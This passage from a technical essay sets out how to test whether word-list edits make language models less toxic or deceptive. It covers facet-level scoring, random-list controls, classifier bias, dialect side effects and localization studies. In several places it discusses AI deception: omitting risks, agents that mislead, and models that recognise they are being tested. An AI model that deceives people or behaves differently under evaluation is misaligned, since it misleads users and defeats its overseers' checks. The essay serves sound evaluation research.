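| Gender predicted by a new classifier | 98.3%, then 88.9% | 98.7%, then 96.5% |

After the edit, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". As a simplified example, suppose "nurse" is (−1, −2), "receptionist" is (−1, −3) and "captain" is (1, 2), where the first number is the word's position along the gender direction. Setting the first number to zero gives all three words a bias of zero, but the second number still separates "captain" from the others.

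Gonen and Goldberg tested only words that they had chosen and labeled using the original direction. They also studied word vectors, which don't produce behavior by themselves. Still, removing a deception direction from a language model and then checking the model's score along that direction would repeat the mistake.

### A procedure for judging an edit

1. **Write down the claim first.** "The model swears less" and "the model is less toxic" need different tests. An editor who chooses the claim after seeing the results can always find one that fits.
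2. **Test the scorer on labelled texts from every facet.** A scorer may react to the same words as the list, in which case it will report success whenever those words disappear.
3. **Score every facet separately, including those with no listed words.** An average can improve a lot when only some of the facets do.
4. **Rebuild the edit from a second list.** Different people should collect the words from different sources. If the result changes, it belongs to the first list and not to the concept.
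5. **Repeat the edit with random lists.** Any large enough change to a model can alter its behaviour, and this shows how much of the effect has nothing to do with the chosen words.
6. **Build another direction from labelled examples.** If a facet fails to improve, this helps to show whether the list missed it or the editing method can't change it.
7. **Change the form of the test and include negative cases.** An edit may have attached itself to a phrase.
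8. **Test nearby harmless uses and the language of different communities.** These are the abilities that an edit is most likely to damage.

For deception, the third step needs raters who know the facts, because reading the output alone isn't enough. The tester has to give the model a set of facts and a reason to mislead, then ask raters who know those facts whether the answer would leave a reader with a false belief. To test omission, for example, the facts could include a serious risk that the user needs to hear about. Raters who saw only the answer couldn't tell that the risk was missing.

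The second list should produce a similar but not identical edit. In the earlier illustration, two ten-word lists from the same facet had a cosine of only 0.71. Edits that select neurons need a different standard. If each list selects 100 of 100,000 neurons, two random selections of that size would share 0.1 neurons on average, so ten shared neurons would be far more than chance. The other 90 neurons in each selection would still depend on who wrote the list.

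Differences in behaviour matter more than differences in the neurons selected:

| Components chosen | Changes in behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The exact words don't matter much, although both lists may have the same gap |
| Different | Similar | Editing several parts of the model has the same effect |
| Similar | Different | The edits differ in strength, or the tests are too small |
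| Different | Different | The result depends on the list |

The random lists need as many words as the real one, with similar numbers of token forms and similar frequencies, because weakening common words disrupts more text. The edits also need to be the same size. Cui and colleagues used related controls, comparing their concept directions with random ones of the same length and their edits with edits to the same number of random columns. Random words are a closer match than random numbers because they share properties with the real list, such as being mostly English. A coherent list about something irrelevant, such as cooking, is an even stricter control. The evaluation-awareness edit had no published control of this kind.

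The probability that the real list beats all 19 random lists by luck is 1 in 20. With 99 random lists, it is 1 in 100.

The seventh step comes from work on editing facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) examined edits to statements, such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. Replacing "is" with "is not" in either the sentence used for the edit or the one used for the test made little difference. The edits seem to have linked her name to "English" mostly regardless of the words in between, and the usual success scores didn't reveal this because they include no negative cases. For a deception edit, a tester could ask for one message that hides a car's faults from a buyer and another that doesn't hide them. If the edited model responds to both requests in the same way, the edit is probably tied to the word "hide".

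### An average that hides two facets

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an editor uses a list of 40 words to make a chatbot less toxic. A second list has six words for threats. Neither list has words for implicit hate. The tester gives each version of the model 500 prompts per facet, and raters who don't know which version they are reading decide whether each response is toxic.

| Facet | Words on the first list | Unedited | First list | Second list | Average of 19 random lists | Labelled examples |
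|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 24 | 60% | 12% | 15% | 57% | 18% |
| Insult | 12 | 50% | 20% | 22% | 48% | 20% |
| Identity attack | 4 | 40% | 26% | 24% | 38% | 18% |
| Threat | 0 | 30% | 29% | 18% | 29% | 14% |
| Implicit hate | 0 | 30% | 31% | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Average | | 42% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 40.2% | 18% |

Editing with the first list lowers average toxicity by 44%, and comparison with the random lists shows that most of this reduction is due to the choice of words. But the edit hasn't reduced threats or implicit hate. With 500 prompts per facet, differences of less than about six points could be due to chance.

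In the other columns, the second list reduces threats, so adding words for threats might fix that gap. Neither list reduces implicit hate, but the labelled examples do, so the model can change in this respect, and the editor needs something other than words. For profanity, the first list does better than the examples, so an editor who only wanted less swearing could reasonably use that list alone.

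### When the list and the scorer share a bias

Human ratings are expensive, so most studies use a classifier. Suppose 100 of a model's responses are toxic, and 60 of them contain an offensive word. The classifier flags 95% of toxic responses with such a word and 25% of those without, so it flags 57 + 10 = 67. An edit then makes the model express the same hostility in politer language, and only ten of the 100 responses now contain an offensive word. The classifier flags 9.5 + 22.5 = 32 of them. Measured toxicity has fallen by 52%, even though all 100 responses are still toxic.

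These detection rates are invented, but real classifiers also rely heavily on particular words. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on tweets that people had labelled. It classified 94% of tweets correctly, but it wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words and 10% of those that mentioned a minority identity with a word such as "Muslim". It also flagged 86% of the harmless tweets that contained slurs or similar terms, though this figure is probably based on very few tweets. The classifier had learned this from its data, in which the presence of a swear word had a correlation of 0.67 with the toxic label. One method for removing the bias lowered overall accuracy to 90% and raised the share of harmless identity mentions wrongly flagged to 14%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that correcting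 the labels works better than repairing a classifier trained on biased ones.

Perspective has the same weakness. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, profanity accounted for 82% of the comments that Perspective scored high and participants scored low. In a second group, which seems to consist of comments that Perspective underrated, 39% were identity attacks, 9% were threats and only 3% were profanity. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) likewise found that most tweets with very high scores were harmless swearing, and *Critical Perspectives* (2023) criticises Perspective's heavy reliance on offensive words, since so much hateful text contains none. A word list made of profanity would therefore do best on the facet of toxicity that Perspective detects most readily, and its failures would be in the facets that Perspective is worst at detecting.

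Using a different classifier may not help. The DPO neuron study scored its ten-word edit with Detoxify. Hartmann and colleagues point out that, according to its documentation, Detoxify rates profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". They also describe how Perspective was used to label training data, filter the texts that models learned from, and then evaluate the finished models. A model that inherits Perspective's errors scores well because Perspective makes the same errors when evaluating it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, for instance, steers a language model using two small models trained on Jigsaw's comments, then scores the results with Jigsaw's Perspective.

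Attempts to keep the filter and the scorer independent can fall short. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a separate classifier to filter a model's output so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and score it. But they trained the classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, which also built Perspective. A tester should therefore check where a scorer's labels came from as well as who built it.

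The scorer also has to stay the same before and after the edit. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. An editor who scored the original model in one year and the edited model in another could have reported a large improvement even if the edit had no effect. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with it.

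Classifier scores are still useful, though more for detecting the first large improvement than for deciding whether a further small one is real. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the output of their detoxified models, and average human ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores. The ratings and scores diverged after strong detoxification, when most of the texts with very high scores were false alarms. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

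Human raters in that study agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most texts from a detoxified model are also harmless, so a random sample gives raters little to judge. Welbl and colleagues therefore added extra texts with high toxicity scores and used weights to correct for the oversampling. A tester looking for polite hostility should also give raters many low-scoring responses to prompts about it, because hostile responses that the classifier misses get low scores. Counting phrases can't replace classifiers or human raters, as the refusal check that found no refusals from a cautious model showed.

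### What the edit damages

The best-known evidence on side effects is now old and comes from methods that used labelled comments. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2. One method, which steers the model's internal state, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also varied the strength of another method. Perplexity on African American English was initially about three times as high as on White-Aligned English, and it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest settings.

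Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2 also noticed the difference. The detoxified models' continuations strayed from the topic more when the tweet was in African American English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention the groups they attack.

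Welbl and colleagues found similar damage in models trained on filtered text. Their original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered ones did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Filtering also made a classifier slightly worse at recognising toxicity from the model's internal vectors.

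Perplexity can make such damage look small. Suppose an edit makes a model 100 times less likely to write any given text about a particular group. Spread over a text of $n$ tokens, the average loss per token rises by

$$\frac{\ln 100}{n}$$

which is about 0.046 for 100 tokens and raises perplexity by less than 5%. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this for filters that reject some of a model's output. A large rise in perplexity is a warning, but a small one doesn't show that the model still writes about everyone. The tester also has to give it prompts about different groups and in different dialects, and read what it writes.

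Newer evidence is mainly about how edits affect a model's general abilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, found a layer to edit by comparing a model's internal states for safe and unsafe responses, without using a word list. They tested the edit on harmful requests that differed from the one used to make it, which guards against edits that work only on their own example. In Mistral 7B, the share of safe responses rose from 47.3% to 96.8%, but the model's score for answering factual questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5 and its summarising score fell from 16.4 to 13.0. They did not report results by dialect. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the warning about minority dialects, but the evidence they cite for the effect on language models is Xu and colleagues' study. How much a word-list edit harms a dialect in a current model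 is still largely unknown.

Side effects can also appear close to the target. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests each edit to a moral judgement with ten "neighbourhood prompts". If an edit makes a model describe one neglect of duty as autonomy instead of irresponsibility, these prompts test whether the model also excuses other irresponsible acts. For a deception edit, the prompts should include fraud warnings, detective stories, surprise parties and keeping a customer's password secret.

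### A successful edit can be in the wrong place

Even if an edit passes all these tests, we may not be able to infer that the list found where the model stores the concept. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this kind of inference with 652 facts that the model GPT-J could reproduce. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate which feed-forward layers carried the information, then tried to overwrite the fact at various layers with the editing method ROME.

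If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers that carried the fact. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average scores were above 96% in every layer except the last, so there wasn't much other variation to explain. But the result was similar with other editing methods and measures of success. Even when the aim was to erase a fact, tracing added very little. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

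Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness, which is closer to deception. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. With a standard steering method, editing these heads made answers more truthful, and editing random heads did much less. When they optimised the edits, random heads did just as well as the chosen ones, which weakens the evidence that the chosen heads are special. Both sets of edits were nearly as effective as retraining the whole model. Wang and Veitch then optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these heads worked as well as the larger sets, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

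If the real list outperforms random lists, that shows only that its words helped under that particular editing method. A better method might produce the same behaviour using components that no word on the list would have selected.

The main reply is that some kinds of localization do help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that methods that trace effects on the output often do no better than editing the whole model. They looked for the layers where a model retrieves a fact, before later components turn it into an answer. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to those layers held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. All the localizations they compared, including a random one, had the same number of parameters, so the size of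 the edit doesn't explain the difference.

Guo and colleagues studied facts about athletes and similar subjects, so the result may not extend to toxicity or deception. It still gives reason for caution about word lists, because vocabulary projection also favours components based on their effect on the output. It is also hard to know in advance when localization will help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of AI agents' failures in five model families, found no easy measurement that predicts whether a localized edit will beat imitation.

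### Do only the results matter?

An engineer might object that it doesn't matter whether the edit reached the concept if the edited model behaves well. Hase and colleagues' results support this objection, since they show that an edit can work without a correct account of where the model stores the information. Someone who edits a chatbot so that it insults fewer customers doesn't need to prove that the word list found the neurons that produce insults.

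But most of the procedure measures what the model does, through separate scores for each facet, a sound scorer and tests of side effects, so an engineer who skips these steps doesn't know the edit's results. *Human Interventions as Labels* suggests a practical check on whether the people supervising a system have to step in less often after the edit.

The second list and the random lists help more with explanation, which matters when the tests can't cover the model's future use. A tester can try a homework assistant on thousands of typical questions, but would have much more difficulty sampling every situation in which an agent might benefit from misleading someone, especially if the model can recognise a test. The editor then has to predict behaviour outside the tests, and a result that depends on one person's choice of words is a poor basis for that prediction.

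Sometimes a narrow list is all anyone needs. A broadcaster may want a model that never writes certain words in subtitles, in which case the list is the complete domain and there is nothing left to sample. The editor still has to include every token form and common misspelling, and check that harmless words built from the same fragments survive. Broader claims need more:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
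|---|---|
| The model rarely writes these words | Counts of all their forms in new output |
| The model swears less | Human ratings, and profanity that isn't on the list |
| The model is less toxic | Ratings for every facet, from a scorer that doesn't share the list's bias |
| The model deceives people less | Tests with known facts, for every facet of deception |
| The list found the parts responsible | A second list, random lists, and optimised edits in other places |
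| The concept is gone | All of the above, plus new classifiers, other question formats and attempts to retrain it |

The last claim is rarely worth making. A model that can still recognise an insult will probably fail the test with a new classifier, but for most purposes it is useful for the model to keep that ability.

### A reporting form

The entries describe the invented edit from the results table.

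| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Less profanity and fewer insults in English responses |
| Model and edit | Exact version, layers and components changed, strength, and how the editor chose it |
| Word list | 40 words: 24 for profanity, 12 for insults, 4 for identity attacks |
| Facets without words | Threats, implicit hate |
| Scorer | People who didn't know which model they were reading; agreement between them |
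| Results by facet | Profanity 60% to 12%, insults 50% to 20%, identity attacks 40% to 26%, threats 30% to 29%, implicit hate 30% to 31% |
| Second list | Similar, except that threats fell to 18% |
| Random lists | 19 lists; average toxicity fell from 42% to 40.2% |
| Labelled examples | Every facet improved, with implicit hate at 20% |
| Other formats and negative cases | Not tested |
| Side effects | Perplexity on general text only; dialects and complaints about abuse not tested |
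| Claims the results don't support | Fewer threats, less implicit hate, or any claim about where the model represents toxicity |
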